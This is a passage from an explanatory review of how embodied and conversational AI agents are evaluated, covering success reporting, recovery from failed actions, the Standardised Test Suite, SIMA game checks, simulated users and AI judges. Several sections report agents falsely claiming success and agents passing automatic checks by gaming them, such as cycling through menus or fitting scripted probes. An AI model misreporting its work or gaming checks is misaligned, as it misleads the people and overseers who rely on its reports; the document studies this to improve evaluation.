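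Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B completed almost the same share of 1,000 episodes (40.4% and 39.9%), but Doubao both completed the task and reported it correctly in 37.1% of episodes, compared with only 17.4% for InternVL. InternVL often reached the goal and kept going until its budget ran out. For example, an agent might turn on a lamp as asked, then keep wandering around the house without telling the person it has finished.

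GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 more often made the opposite mistake of reporting something false. The gap between the two scores can be small even when an agent makes such mistakes. An agent that always claimed success would report every completed task correctly, so its gap would be zero, but its reports would be worthless. Chen and colleagues therefore count false reports separately.

*CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests robot manipulation without a conversation partner, counts missing reports separately from wrong ones because an agent that runs out of budget has no chance to report whether it succeeded. Three configurations wrongly claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts.

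Models make false reports partly because they treat attempted actions as successful. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to judge their own progress before, during and after household tasks in a simulator, with no conversation involved. The test sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier progress, for example by making the agent drop a key it had to put on a table. The models often reported progress when nothing had changed and failed to notice when progress had been undone. They also overestimated their progress more as the task went on.

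The models made these errors even though they received a record of all their earlier actions and text listing the positions and available states of the objects in view, so forgetting and poor visual perception can't fully explain the errors. The models' stated confidence was too high, but it still helped to separate right judgements from wrong ones, so an agent could use low confidence as a reason to check again.

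An agent can also stop too early because it misreads another person's reply. In a case from *EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026), an agent inspected a simulated scene and sent a report that left out some of the required facts. The recipient acknowledged the report, and the agent took this as proof that the task was complete. Similarly, if the person in the kitchen says "thanks", that shows they heard the agent, but not that Anna wants the cup it named.

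### Recovering from a failed action

To measure how having to recover affects success, Wei and colleagues ran 180 tasks twice, once normally and once with a planned problem. The agent might drop an object, open a door only partway or find that something had moved. These problems lowered success rates by 2.2 to 13.1 percentage points.

GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell the most, from 72.8% to 59.6%, while the much weaker Molmo2-ER-4B's fell the least, from 11.7% to 9.4%. Molmo2's drop was small because it seldom succeeded even without a problem. In the episodes where the problem actually occurred, GPT-6 Astra recovered more often, succeeding 70.8% of the time compared with 16.4% for Molmo2.

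RoboBrain2.5-8B recovered in 53.3% of cases where a door closed only partway, but in only 7.4% of cases where a grasp slipped. A half-open door may be easier to notice than an empty hand, and calling "close" again is enough to shut it.

In other cases, repeating an action does not help because the agent chose the wrong action. In an example from *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, a model from DeepSeek washed some soap and put it in the bathtub, but the task required putting it in the basin inside the tub, which the simulator treats as a separate place. The model met one of the task's three conditions. Gemini 3.8 made the same mistake, but then picked the soap up again, put it in the basin and met all three.

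Many models do not change their approach like this, even when they receive an error message. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested models in two household simulators, VirtualHome and ALFWorld, without conversation. In ALFWorld, RoboBrain2.0-32B immediately repeated the same request after 84.3% of failed actions. Qwen3.5-27B did so after 18.4%, but still completed only about a quarter of the tasks in which an action had failed, so recovering takes more than avoiding a repeat.

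### Is the weak link seeing or keeping track?

Better perception helped the models only slightly in SCOPER. Wei and colleagues gave them an accurate text description of every object in the current view, including whether it was open, switched on or dirty. This raised success rates by 2.1 to 3.6 points, whereas telling the models whether their last action had worked raised them by 6.8 to 12.4 points.

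Albinhassan and colleagues found almost the reverse in an agent they built from two parts. First, a model explores the home using camera images and records where the relevant objects are. Then a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, following formal rules that prevent, for example, putting a glass into a closed dishwasher.

With three sizes of Qwen3.5, this agent succeeded in 94.5% to 99.5% of VirtualHome tasks and 90.3% to 97.8% of ALFWorld tasks. The researchers assigned each failure to the earliest stage that made success impossible. Averaged over the three sizes, an incomplete or wrong picture of the scene caused every VirtualHome failure (2.3% of tasks) and most ALFWorld failures (4.5% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for other causes). In one typical case, the model overlooked a fork that blended into a tabletop.

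The two results fit together because the systems already did different things well.

| | Models in SCOPER | Two-part agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Written instruction, sometimes with conditions to discover | Exact symbolic goal |
| Choosing actions | The model decides after each step | A planner searches using the simulator's rules |
| Checking actions | The model judges from images | Text feedback while exploring; no checks while carrying out the plan |
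| Deliberate problems | In some tasks | None |
| Main remaining failures | Early stops and exhausted budgets | Objects not found or not recognised |

When an agent gets better at keeping track of its task, faulty sight can become its main cause of failure even if its sight hasn't changed. Suppose an agent sees everything it needs in 95% of tasks and, independently, keeps track of the task in 45%. It succeeds in about 43% (0.95 × 0.45), and perfect sight would add only about 2 points. If a planner raises the second figure to 99%, the agent succeeds in 94% of tasks, and faulty sight plays a part in more than four-fifths of the remaining failures.

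Albinhassan and colleagues' comparison supports this explanation. When Qwen3.5-27B controlled the agent without the planner, it failed 37.5% of VirtualHome tasks, nearly always because it reached the step limit. In ALFWorld, it reached the limit in 44.8% of tasks and stopped too early in another 13.4%. With the planner, the same model rarely failed, and when it did, the failure was due to what it had or hadn't seen.

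The two studies also use "seeing" in different senses. The descriptions in SCOPER never covered objects outside the current view, so they could not help an agent that had not looked in the right room. For the two-part agent, a picture also counts as incomplete when the search never reached some objects. Wei and colleagues caution that their two kinds of help contained different information, so the gains do not show whether sight or judgement matters more.

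The two-part agent would be harder to use with a live person because its planner receives an exact goal instead of a spoken request, and the agent carries out the finished plan without looking again. If somebody moves the cup in the meantime, the plan fails.

### Why more caution is not enough

One remedy for early stopping is to make the agent check its work. Wei and colleagues added a memory of what the agent had seen, a list of open requirements, a check of the images before and after each action, and a controller that limits repeated attempts and exploration. The table shows how episodes ended with Qwen3.8-27B.

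| Version | Succeeded | Stopped too early | Reached a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 18.5% | 39.0% | 42.5% |
| With the controller | 22.4% | 45.3% | 32.3% |
| With memory and checks | 23.9% | 20.1% | 56.1% |
| With all of these | 37.3% | 20.4% | 42.3% |

Memory and checks halved the early stops, but they also made the agent more cautious, and many episodes then ran out of calls. The controller alone had the opposite effect. Combining memory, checks and the controller doubled the success rate. GPT-6 Astra gained less (4.8 points) because it already made fewer early stops and recovered better.

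These additions also made each episode with Qwen3.8-27B take 2.16 times as long. The delay did not affect the scores because SCOPER counts calls rather than seconds, but a person waiting for the agent to finish would notice it.

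## How do researchers decide whether the agent did what was asked?

An agent may report success when it has failed, so researchers need a separate judgement. A person who asks an agent for a red cup can see whether it arrived, but a team that trains hundreds of versions of an agent can't have people spend days with each one. The team needs a faster test whose results still match the judgements those people would have made.

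DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team compared four measures in the Playhouse, where a setter gives instructions or asks questions and a solver responds. Most of the agents were variants of MIA, which the team introduced in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). Like the Playroom agents, MIA receives small images and typed text but no audio. It learned by imitating nearly three years' worth of recorded play between people.

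### Predicting a person's next action

The least demanding measure tests how well the agent predicts a person's actions, without having the agent act. Software plays back a recording that the agent has not trained on. At each moment, it shows the agent what the human solver saw and records the probability the agent gave to the action the person took next. The researchers then average the logarithms of these probabilities. A score closer to zero means better prediction.

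This average weights every moment equally, and the human players were idle 69% of the time. Suppose a person does nothing in 99 of a recording's 100 moments and grasps a cup in the other. Agent A gives a probability of 0.95 to each idle moment and 0.5 to the grasp. Agent B gives 0.99 to each idle moment and 0.01 to the grasp. Agent B scores slightly better (−0.056 against −0.058), although it would almost never pick up the cup.

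The recordings also cover only situations that people got into. When an agent acts for itself, a small error can lead to a situation that no recording covers, and how well the agent predicts human play doesn't show whether it can recover.

Both problems may help explain what the team saw while developing MIA. Some changes to its architecture improved the log probabilities but made its behaviour worse. Some versions behaved better even though they fitted their training recordings far too closely and so predicted new ones badly. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) reports a similar result for SIMA 1, the SIMA Team's first agent, in commercial games, where log probabilities were at most weakly related to performance beyond the most basic skills.

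### Writing the check as code

The team used six kinds of scripted probe in the Playhouse: going somewhere, lifting an object, putting one object next to another, naming a colour, counting, and saying whether something exists. For each probe, a program fills in a template to produce an instruction such as "place a duck on top of the table". The probes run automatically during training, and researchers can use the scores to see which skills need work, such as counting.

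The check is hard to write. For "lift the duck", a programmer has to decide how high counts as lifted, and whether a chair must be lifted as high as a duck. For a question such as "what are you looking at right now", the program would have to recognise every reasonable answer. Most of what people ask for in the Playhouse has no probe.

A probe can also stop being informative once researchers optimise for it. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* points out that somebody could design an agent that moves objects perfectly but can't produce a word. That agent would still do very well on a probe about moving objects.

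### Letting people judge live

Interactive evaluation comes closest to measuring what the researchers want to know. A person plays the setter for five minutes, gives the agent an average of 3.5 instructions, and judges whether it carried them out. MIA succeeded in 75% of these interactions, though the people were not trying to make it fail.

The team ran about 2,200 such episodes for each agent, so scoring one version took roughly 183 hours of play, excluding breaks and set-up. The score is also hard to interpret, because people choose their own instructions. Different people score the same agent differently, and one person's scores for it vary from day to day.

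People also tend to give somewhat easier instructions to weaker agents, which can hide a real difference in ability. Suppose a strong agent succeeds at 90% of easy instructions and 60% of hard ones, and a weak agent at 80% and 50%. If people give the strong agent equal numbers of each, it scores 75%. If they notice that the weak agent is struggling and make 80% of its instructions easy, the weak agent scores 74%. Their scores in the live test then differ by only one point, even though the strong agent is 10 points better on both easy and hard instructions.

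### How the Standardised Test Suite works

The STS keeps the human judgement but gives every agent the same situations. It has five steps:

1. Researchers choose a situation from a recording of two people playing, such as the moment when the setter asks for a ball from the shelf.
2. Software restores the room and replays the recording. The agent receives what the human solver saw, and the software makes it take the same actions that the human took.
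3. At a chosen point, often just after the instruction, the agent takes control.
4. The agent acts for a fixed time while the software records the result, called a continuation.
5. People watch the video and mark the first moment of success or failure. An agent that fails first and then succeeds has failed.

The first suite had 16 categories, such as lifting, arranging and answering yes/no questions, with ten scenarios in each. The instruction about touching a candle with a pillow came from one of these 160 scenarios. The team selected the scenarios from a month of recordings kept out of training, and included easy ones so that researchers could also use the suite to compare weak agents.

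Each agent played every scenario ten times, which gave 1,600 continuations. The agent picks its actions partly at random, so a single run could succeed by luck. An agent's STS score is the percentage of its continuations that people marked as successful.

### How closely the measures agree

To compare the measures, the team ranked its agents by each one and calculated the rank correlation between that ranking and the one from interactive evaluation. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the agents in the same order, 0 means that the orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. With five agents, a measure that swaps first place with second and third with fourth has a rank correlation of 0.8.

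| Measure | Who or what judges | Rank correlation with interactive evaluation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | A formula | 0.46 | Idle moments count as much as decisive ones |
| Scripted probes | A program | 0.64 | Few kinds of task; agents can specialise in them |
| STS | People watching videos | 0.81 | Nobody responds to the agent after it takes control |
| Interactive evaluation | The person giving the instructions | – | People adapt their instructions to the agent |

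The rank correlation of 0.81 means that if one agent ranks well above another on the STS, it will probably also do better with live users. It doesn't mean that an agent's STS score is close to its success rate with them, because a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences. Log probabilities and the probes were mainly useful for spotting bad agents early. Many of the better agents had almost the same log probabilities, and the probes became less informative once agents reached a certain level.

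The correlation may well be lower elsewhere, because the agents were closely related and the team based its scenario categories largely on the prompts it used in interactive evaluation, which makes agreement more likely. The paper also suggests choosing scenarios by how much they improve the correlation. A suite built that way would need to be tested on new agents to show that the improvement was real.

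Judging a recording is faster than playing with the agent live, because a rater can skip through the video and doesn't have to think of an instruction. The STS needed less than a sixth of the human hours that interactive evaluation did. With 25% fewer annotators, the team could test 5.5 times as many agents a month, and went on to test more than 500.

The STS could also test agents that were too slow for live play, because the simulator can wait for the agent. The team's largest model, MIA\*\*, got an STS score although it was too slow for interactive evaluation. Many of the other agents ran at about half the speed needed for live play. Scoring slow agents helped the team find out whether larger models were worth speeding up, but a high STS score is no evidence that an agent can answer a live person in time.

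### What a human score of 73% means

People who played the same scenarios succeeded only about 73% of the time on average, while experts came close to 100%. To find out why, the team reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures.

| Source of the failure | Problem | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Made no attempt | 25 |
| Player | Was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| Player | Ran out of time | 13 |
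| Player | Could not control the avatar | 2 |
| Rater | Applied the criteria very strictly | 15 |
| Rater | Had to judge an ambiguous result | 15 |
| Rater | Marked a success as a failure | 11 |

In 41 of the 100 cases, the problem was the judging. Some raters rejected a row of potted plants because one was lying on its side, or failed a player for typing something unnecessary in the chat. Others disagreed with players about whether an object was pink. If the same share held for all human failures, and all of those attempts counted as successes, the human score would rise from 73% to about 84%.

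The team's best agents roughly matched the average human score, but a quarter of the reviewed human failures came from players who hadn't tried. Attentive, practised players would clearly outscore the agents.

Raters also make errors. The team tested them by mixing in videos whose correct answers it already knew. The raters reached nearly 90% balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on true successes and on true failures. If they judged 90% of each correctly, an agent that succeeded in 60% of runs would score 58% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), and one that succeeded in 30% would score 34%. The gap between the agents would shrink from 30 points to 24, but their order would stay the same. The order could change if raters were stricter with some agents than with others.

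### Correct answers without sight

A version of MIA that received no images failed almost completely at following instructions. But it did reasonably well at answering questions about rooms it couldn't see.

A blind agent can answer many questions correctly because they have only a few possible answers, some more common than others. If the right answer to "is there a duck in the room?" is "yes" 70% of the time, an agent that always says "yes" will score 70%. An agent can learn such patterns from the text of past games. A high score for answering questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent can see, unless it is well above a blind agent's score. The STS score had no penalty for guessing, and the team left adding one for later work.

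An agent can also succeed by guessing from what it sees and ignoring the instruction. The SIMA Team gives the example of a scene with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot. An agent that starts cutting the carrot may have understood the request, or it may have done the obvious thing with those objects. The team therefore recommends testing several different instructions from the same starting point. In its research environments, the team also added distractors, objects that the agent should leave alone. Touching one ended the episode as a failure, even if the agent might have gone on to complete the task.

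### Where the replay breaks down

After the agent takes control, the software makes the recorded setter stand still and say nothing, because the setter's original words and movements would make little sense as responses to what the agent does.

Because the setter in the STS is a recording, the suite can't test two-way conversation. If the setter asked for "the ball" in a room with two, a good agent might ask which one, but it would get no reply and would run out of time unless it guessed. The suite could therefore favour an agent that guesses over one that asks. It also can't test handing an object to the setter, because the setter never takes it.

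The team suggests splitting a conversation into several scenarios that each test the agent's next remark. But each scenario starts from what the human solver said, so an agent that would have said something different earlier is never tested on how the conversation would then have gone. Another option is to have a second AI agent play the setter.

Replaying also requires software that can restore the world to exactly the same state, down to the position of every toy. The team had to build and maintain this ability as the Playhouse grew more complex. Outside researchers can't run the suite because DeepMind did not release the environment, the recordings or the rating tools.

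### Training on people's judgements

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the same team used the STS to test a new training method. People watched 364,690 episodes and marked about 5.1 million moments when the solver made progress or went wrong. The team trained a model to predict these marks, then used its predictions as rewards for an agent that had first been trained to imitate people.

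The researchers built a harder suite from 162 scenarios, chosen at random from games in which they had asked people to challenge the agent. They again ran ten continuations of each scenario. Raters scored the agent with the extra training significantly higher than the one that only imitated people, and higher than an imitating agent more than twice its size. The agent with the extra training also finished tasks faster.

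The team also trained an agent on the six scripted probes, using the probes' own success checks as rewards. The agent did well on the probes but poorly on the STS, so this training did little to prepare it for instructions that people had made up. This result is stronger evidence against relying on probes than the rank correlation of 0.64, because it shows what happens when a team optimises for them.

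In live tests, the agent trained on human judgements succeeded 89% of the time, about 93% of the rate for people in the same role. This implies that people succeeded in about 96% of live interactions, far above the 73% in the original STS. Live and STS percentages aren't directly comparable, because both the tasks and the judges differed. In a live game, the judge is the person who set the task, who knows what they meant and can see that a slightly crooked row is good enough.

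A smaller experiment in the study shows that live tests can miss weaknesses too. It compared the main agent, which had practised with replays of human setters, with another agent trained with an AI setter that made up its own instructions. The two did equally well in live tests and on the original, easier STS scenarios, but the second agent did significantly worse on the 162 hard ones. People who are not looking for weaknesses may not find them in five minutes. A suite that agreed perfectly with live tests would not have revealed this difference either, so agreement can't be the only goal.

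The researchers also repeated the cycle on one task, building towers. They collected 55,000 episodes of people asking an agent to build a tower, trained a new agent on the resulting judgements, and then did the same with another 66,000 episodes. On a test suite made for this task, the second agent scored higher than people did. This kind of training generally improved moving things more than talking, possibly because the replayed setters could not react to what the agent said, which gave the agent little chance to practise conversation.

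### Judging agents in commercial games

The SIMA Team could not copy the STS directly because commercial games load slowly and seldom let researchers restore an exact moment. The team instead starts its agents from saved games, without replaying what came before, and checks their success with whichever of three methods the game allows.

| Check | Where the SIMA 2 tests use it | What it can judge |
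|---|---|---|
| Engine state | Research environments and Minecraft | Positions, collected items and other recorded events |
| Text or colours on the screen, sometimes with the agent's key presses | Eight commercial games | Anything that the game announces or visibly marks |
| Five human ratings per video | Six commercial games | Almost anything a person can see |

On-screen text works well for checking "mine carbon" in No Man's Sky, because the game displays a message when the player collects some. No game displays a message for "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot", so on-screen text can't be used to check that task. A suite made only of automatic checks would therefore lean towards tasks for which the game's designers chose to display a message.

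Human raters can fill this gap, but they cost more. The SIMA 1 team chose raters who had played the game for at least 16 hours and told them to fail an agent that did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task. Taking the majority of five ratings reduces the effect of careless mistakes. If each rater were right 90% of the time and they erred independently, the majority would be right 99% of the time. But if the raters all misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, adding more of them won't help.

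*SIMA 2* made its automatic checks stricter in several ways. The old checks counted a success as soon as the right text appeared, so an agent told to open a certain menu could pass by flicking through all the menus. Where it makes sense for the task, the text now has to stay on the screen for several seconds, which means the agent has to stop at the right menu.

Some tasks also limit how many actions the agent may take after it has finished. This catches an agent that gathers the wood it was asked for and then wanders off or keeps chopping. Giving a second instruction to an agent that doesn't stop would also be hard.

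The team also added many more chains of tasks, in which the agent gets each instruction only after completing the previous one and must complete every step to pass. Chains are closer to a real session, where the person says "now bring it here" once the agent has found the cup. They still don't test conversation, because the next instruction is the same whatever the agent says. Human players in the comparison saw all the steps at the start, so unlike the agent, they could plan ahead.

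The same SIMA 1 agent scored lower on the new suite than on the old one. Scores from the 2024 paper therefore can't serve as a baseline for SIMA 2, and the team tested both agents on the new tasks.

SIMA 2's training raises the same worry as the agent that learned to satisfy six probes. The last stage rewarded SIMA 2 when a program confirmed that it had completed a task or answered a question correctly, and programs also judge many of its tests. However, SIMA 2's lead over SIMA 1 was about as large on the tasks that people judged as on those that programs judged, which suggests that it had not just learned to satisfy the programs.

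### When the check is wrong

A program applies its rule the same way every time, but the rule may not match the instruction. An appendix to *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* examines how much this mismatch can matter. The study is about simulated robot arms handling objects on a table, and the agent doesn't converse with anyone.

In one study, Claude Opus 5.5, which had no training on robot data, controlled a two-armed robot through simple commands, using camera images and the robot's joint readings. It attempted 104 set-ups from two benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo, with up to three attempts at each and 45 minutes per attempt. The benchmarks' own programs checked the final state to decide whether an attempt had succeeded, and the agent did not see the result. Of 204 attempts, 142 failed.

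The researchers then compared each failure with the final state of the simulator and the source code of the success check. The 61 failures that they attributed to the agent made up 43% of the total. The other 81 had three kinds of cause:

- The check required a number that the instruction did not mention, such as a minimum height or an exact target position.
- The instruction was ambiguous, and the check used a different reading from the agent's.
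- The software that the researchers had built between the agent and the benchmark got in the way, for example by limiting how far the arm could reach.

Only the first two are faults in the instruction or the check. In the third, the robot did fail, but a better agent might have failed too. So the study doesn't show that more than half of the verdicts were wrong. Repeated attempts also inflate the count, because a set-up with a hidden threshold can fail three times for the same reason. The results imply that 42 set-ups failed on all three attempts and produced 126 of the 142 failures.

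The researchers left the official success rates unchanged because deciding what an instruction means takes judgement. Many of the agent's failures were also beyond dispute. In one, it reported that it had put two slices of bread in a toaster and pressed the lever, but the bread had not gone down.

Hidden thresholds are common in these benchmarks because their designers expected robots to learn from demonstrations. A robot trained on fifty demonstrations of lifting a pot also learns how high to lift it, but an agent given only the sentence "lift the pot" can't know the required height, and neither could a person. The same problem can affect any scripted probe in a game or a simulated home if the agent hasn't seen examples that satisfy it.

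The researchers recommend stating the required final state in the instruction. An instruction such as "lift the pot at least 10 centimetres" would make the check fair, but people in a kitchen just say "lift the pot", and whether the agent has lifted it far enough depends on what they wanted to do with it.

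## Can simulated users and AI judges replace people in the tests?

In live testing, people talk to the agent during the episode and decide whether it did well. AI models can now do both. A simulated user is a model that plays the person: it makes a request, such as asking for a red cup, answers the agent's questions and may change the request partway through. The recorded setter in the STS, by contrast, says nothing more once the agent takes over. A model judge scores the episode afterwards.

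Researchers can use simulated users and AI judges separately, and either can distort the result. A simulated user that accepts any cup makes the test too easy, even if the scoring is perfect. If an AI judge mistakes a bowl for a cup, the score will be wrong even when a real person was talking to the agent.

### A simulated visitor in a car showroom

In *HODAgent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used simulated users and AI judges to test a humanoid robot that guides visitors around simulated indoor spaces. The robot has camera images and a map of named places, and it can talk while it walks. Each of the 164 test cases specifies the scene, two or three destinations and their order, the visitor's persona, and what the visitor may do.

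In one case, the visitor wants to see a red-and-white compact car, then a white sports car, then a white sofa, and finally asks for a summary of the tour. The language model qwen3.7-plus writes the visitor's turns. It receives the conversation, the robot's visible actions and the state of the scene, but not the robot's plans or memory. It can rephrase a request, but it can't skip a destination or add one. The software moves on to the next destination only when the current step has succeeded, so a false claim by the robot that they have arrived doesn't advance the tour. If the model names a place outside the case, the software discards the turn and sends a prepared sentence.

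The four personas include a novice who wants step-by-step guidance and a visitor in a hurry. In 15 cases, the visitor tells the robot to stop while it is walking and later asks it to continue to the same place.

A rule-based program checks the simulator's records of each episode to see whether the robot reached the right places in the right order and gave the required final reply. Then qwen3.7-plus, this time as a judge, assesses whether the robot's replies were relevant, clear, accurate and suited to the persona, and whether the robot respected any interruption. An episode counts as a success only if it passes both checks.

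Chen and colleagues compared their agent, HODAgent, with ReAct, a simpler design that chooses each step from the latest request, observation and result. HODAgent also keeps a record of finished and pending goals. The table shows the published percentages converted to numbers of episodes.

| Agent and model | Passed both | Passed only the task check | Passed only the service check | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
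| ReAct, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 123 (75.0%) | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| HODAgent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 139 (84.8%) | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| ReAct, Qwen3.6-27B | 119 (72.6%) | 4 | 7 | 34 |
| HODAgent, Qwen3.6-27B | 150 (91.5%) | 8 | 5 | 1 |

The two verdicts differed in 7% to 14% of episodes, depending on the agent and model. In one of these, HODAgent reached a sofa and, seven times in 22 seconds, told a visitor in a hurry that they had arrived. In another, ReAct ignored an order to stop and walked on to the entrance. Both robots passed the task check, so that check alone would have missed behaviour that most visitors would find annoying or alarming.

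The opposite disagreement is harder to interpret. With the 35B model, HODAgent failed the task check 13 times, and the judge approved its service in 11 of those episodes. The approvals could be correct, since a robot that can't reach the sofa and says so has been honest and clear. Or the judge may have given too much credit for polite replies. Comparing the judge with human ratings would help settle this, but Chen and colleagues leave that to future work.

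The same model also wrote the visitor's requests and judged the replies. If a request is unclear, the model may interpret it the same way when judging as when writing, and mark the robot wrong for a reasonable misunderstanding. *VRIQ* (2026), a visual reasoning test with no embodied agent, faced a similar risk because an OpenAI model both drafted the reference descriptions and served as the judge. The researchers added a judge from Anthropic that would be less likely to share the OpenAI model's biases.

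The four combinations of agent and model produced 656 conversations. If every case had the showroom case's limit of 300 seconds, a person could have spent up to 55 hours just playing the visitor. A simulated visitor saves that time and can interrupt each agent under the same rules, although its exact words vary from run to run.

However, success with a simulated visitor is weak evidence about a spoken conversation, because a written request can't be misheard. When people spoke to a physical Unitree G1 robot running HODAgent, it passed 63.3% of complete tasks, and its microphone did not always pick up what they said. The robot also had no map and was given different tasks, so the lower rate doesn't measure the effect of speech alone.

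### How a simulated user exposes mistakes

*VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how to build a simulated user. The toolkit, which is unrelated to the game-playing harness of the same name, tests conversational agents that have no body or 3D world, here an online shopping assistant and a support agent for an education platform.

Each simulated user starts with a profile, a goal and the information that such a customer would have. The profile may describe preferences and personality, and the goal may be to return an item or fix an exam that won't start. If the support agent tells the simulated user to reschedule an exam, the user can call a mock function that returns a realistic result to report, such as a missing button or no free slots. The researchers can therefore test many problems without changing real accounts.

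Lu and colleagues compared three versions of a simulated customer, one that only called such functions, one that only clicked through web pages, and a hybrid that did both. Each version held 100 conversations with each agent. With GPT-5.4 playing the customer, the hybrid exposed 79 distinct failures in the shopping assistant, compared with 69 for the web version and 64 for the function version. Some failures were false claims, as when the assistant told a customer that it had signed them up for restock notifications, which it had no way to do. In other cases, an agent repeated itself, ignored a request or made an assumption instead of asking a question. AI models identified and counted these failures, so the totals also depend on how reliable those models are.

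One pair of conversations shows how an unrealistic user can hide a failure. When the shopping assistant asked for an order number, the hybrid user gave only the number, and the assistant wrongly concluded that the order did not exist instead of asking for other details. The web version of the user volunteered extra account details that it had collected while clicking through pages, which allowed the assistant to complete the return.

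The same could happen in the simulated kitchen. A real person may say "the red one" and expect the agent to ask which shelf it is on. A simulated user that has the full task description may say "the small red cup on the top shelf", so the agent never has to ask.

### Where simulated users differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, using the same agent. The simulated users gave more information at the start, were more alike, and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. They also often rated the agent more highly than people did.

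Simulated users object less than real ones, so an agent that depends on users to correct it could do worse in tests with simulated users. But an agent that can't cope with vague or impatient people will probably look better in those tests than it is, and the two effects won't necessarily cancel out.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's performance on difficult tasks, overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, and revealed different kinds of failure than tests with people did. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a test that relies on them may miss problems that particularly affect these groups.

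Changing the model that played the user shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. An absolute score such as HODAgent's 84.8% therefore depends partly on the use of qwen3.7-plus as the simulated visitor. HODAgent's lead over ReAct is more reliable because both agents dealt with the same visitor, although a different one might still favour one design.

Designers also have to decide how patient a simulated user is. The showroom visitor allows one retry per step and at most two rounds without progress. A real visitor may walk away after the first mistake or explain the request five times. The simulated visitor is also instructed to follow the robot, so the test doesn't cover visitors who wander off to look at another car.

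The easiest way to give a simulated user a voice is to add speech synthesis to a text model. *SpokenUS* (2026) points out that such a user can never interrupt the agent, because it receives each reply only when the reply is complete. The paper's own simulator controls the timing of its own speech. Voice agents performed worse with it than with other simulated users, which suggests that more orderly simulations had made their task too easy.

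Another way is to plan the interruption. In *IHBench* (2026), a test of voice agents without a body, a planner decides when the user will cut in. The simulated user then writes what to say and marks the point where it interrupted the agent. The user may refer only to what it would have heard by that point. Otherwise, it could object to the second item on a list before the agent had mentioned it. The two voices overlap for 0.15 to 1.2 seconds.

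Setting a simulated user to hesitate or interrupt doesn't guarantee that it will do so in the audio. *Prompts versus Rules* (2026) examines this problem and notes that three widely used voice tests report only the agent's behavior, such as how often it interrupts. If the simulated user was supposed to interrupt ten times but did so twice, a good score is little evidence of how well the agent handles interruptions. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the simulated user's speech as well.

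Almost all of this evidence comes from customer service by text or voice. None of the studies compared simulated users with people looking, pointing and moving in a 3D world, where a simulated user can be unrealistic in more ways.

### Why judges can agree and still be wrong

VideoFDB has no simulated user, but it uses an AI judge that reads transcripts and captions instead of watching the video. Other AI models write the captions.

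Mazumdar and colleagues had three models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic score the same 220 clips, half with the original human replies and half with random baselines. Pairs of judges came within one point of each other on 77% to 89% of the scores, depending on what they were scoring.

That range is less impressive than it sounds, because two judges picking whole numbers from 0 to 5 at random would be within one point of each other 44% of the time (16 of the 36 possible pairs). Agreement was also weakest on the question that depends most on sight, whether the reply suited what the person showed. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, a single judge reached 0.50 on that question, compared with 0.76 for the handling of turns. Averaging the three judges raised these figures to 0.75 and 0.90, but the published scores come from OpenAI's GPT-4o alone. Still, averaging over many clips makes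 comparisons between agents steadier than any single score.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the scores were right, because all three judges read the same captions. Suppose a man grimaces as he mentions his new job, and the captioning model labels it a smile. Every judge would give a low score to an agent that saw the grimace and replied "that sounds tough", and a high score to one that said "congratulations". If such errors lowered a good agent's score by 4 points in 10% of clips, its average would fall by 0.4, which is more than the 0.26-point gap between the two best agents with video on how well their replies fitted the visual events.

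A person watching the video could catch the mistake, but a fourth AI judge wouldn't. Mazumdar and colleagues confirmed that the judges gave the original human replies high scores, but they report no human ratings of the agents' replies. They also acknowledge that their results depend on accurate captions.

Results vary widely in studies that compare model judges with people. In *VRIQ*, the OpenAI judge agreed with human annotators on 92.8% of 1,045 image descriptions. In *EVIDENT* (2026), which covers agents that operate computer screens, judges agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. Judges and people rarely disagreed about whether a task had succeeded, but they disagreed more often about whether the agent's answer was grounded in what was on the screen.

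The AI judge in *OSCAR* (2026) assessed videos of a physical robot handling objects, using 32 frames from each. It matched the human verdict on 78 of 100 clips, rejecting 90% of the failures but accepting only 66% of the successes. With these error rates, agents that actually succeeded 60% and 30% of the time would score about 44% and 27%, shrinking the gap between them from 30 points to 17.

*RoboJudge* (2026) found that models judging AI-generated robot videos sometimes made a more worrying error, inferring that a task was complete when the final state was wrong. In the kitchen, a judge might see a cup on the table and pass the agent without noticing that it was the wrong cup. Models designed for embodied tasks were no more reliable as judges, and two of them gave scores for physical realism that were almost unrelated to people's scores.

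Giving the judge more to look at may not help either. In *BrowserArena* (2025), a test of web agents, GPT-4o chose the same winner as people 79% of the time when it judged from a written record of what the agents did. Agreement fell to 68% when it also saw animated screenshots, and to 48% when it saw only the screenshots. GPT-4o is an old model and the test used only 25 tasks, but the result shows why each judge needs to be compared with people using the same kind of evidence it will score.

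### When an agent learns from the judge

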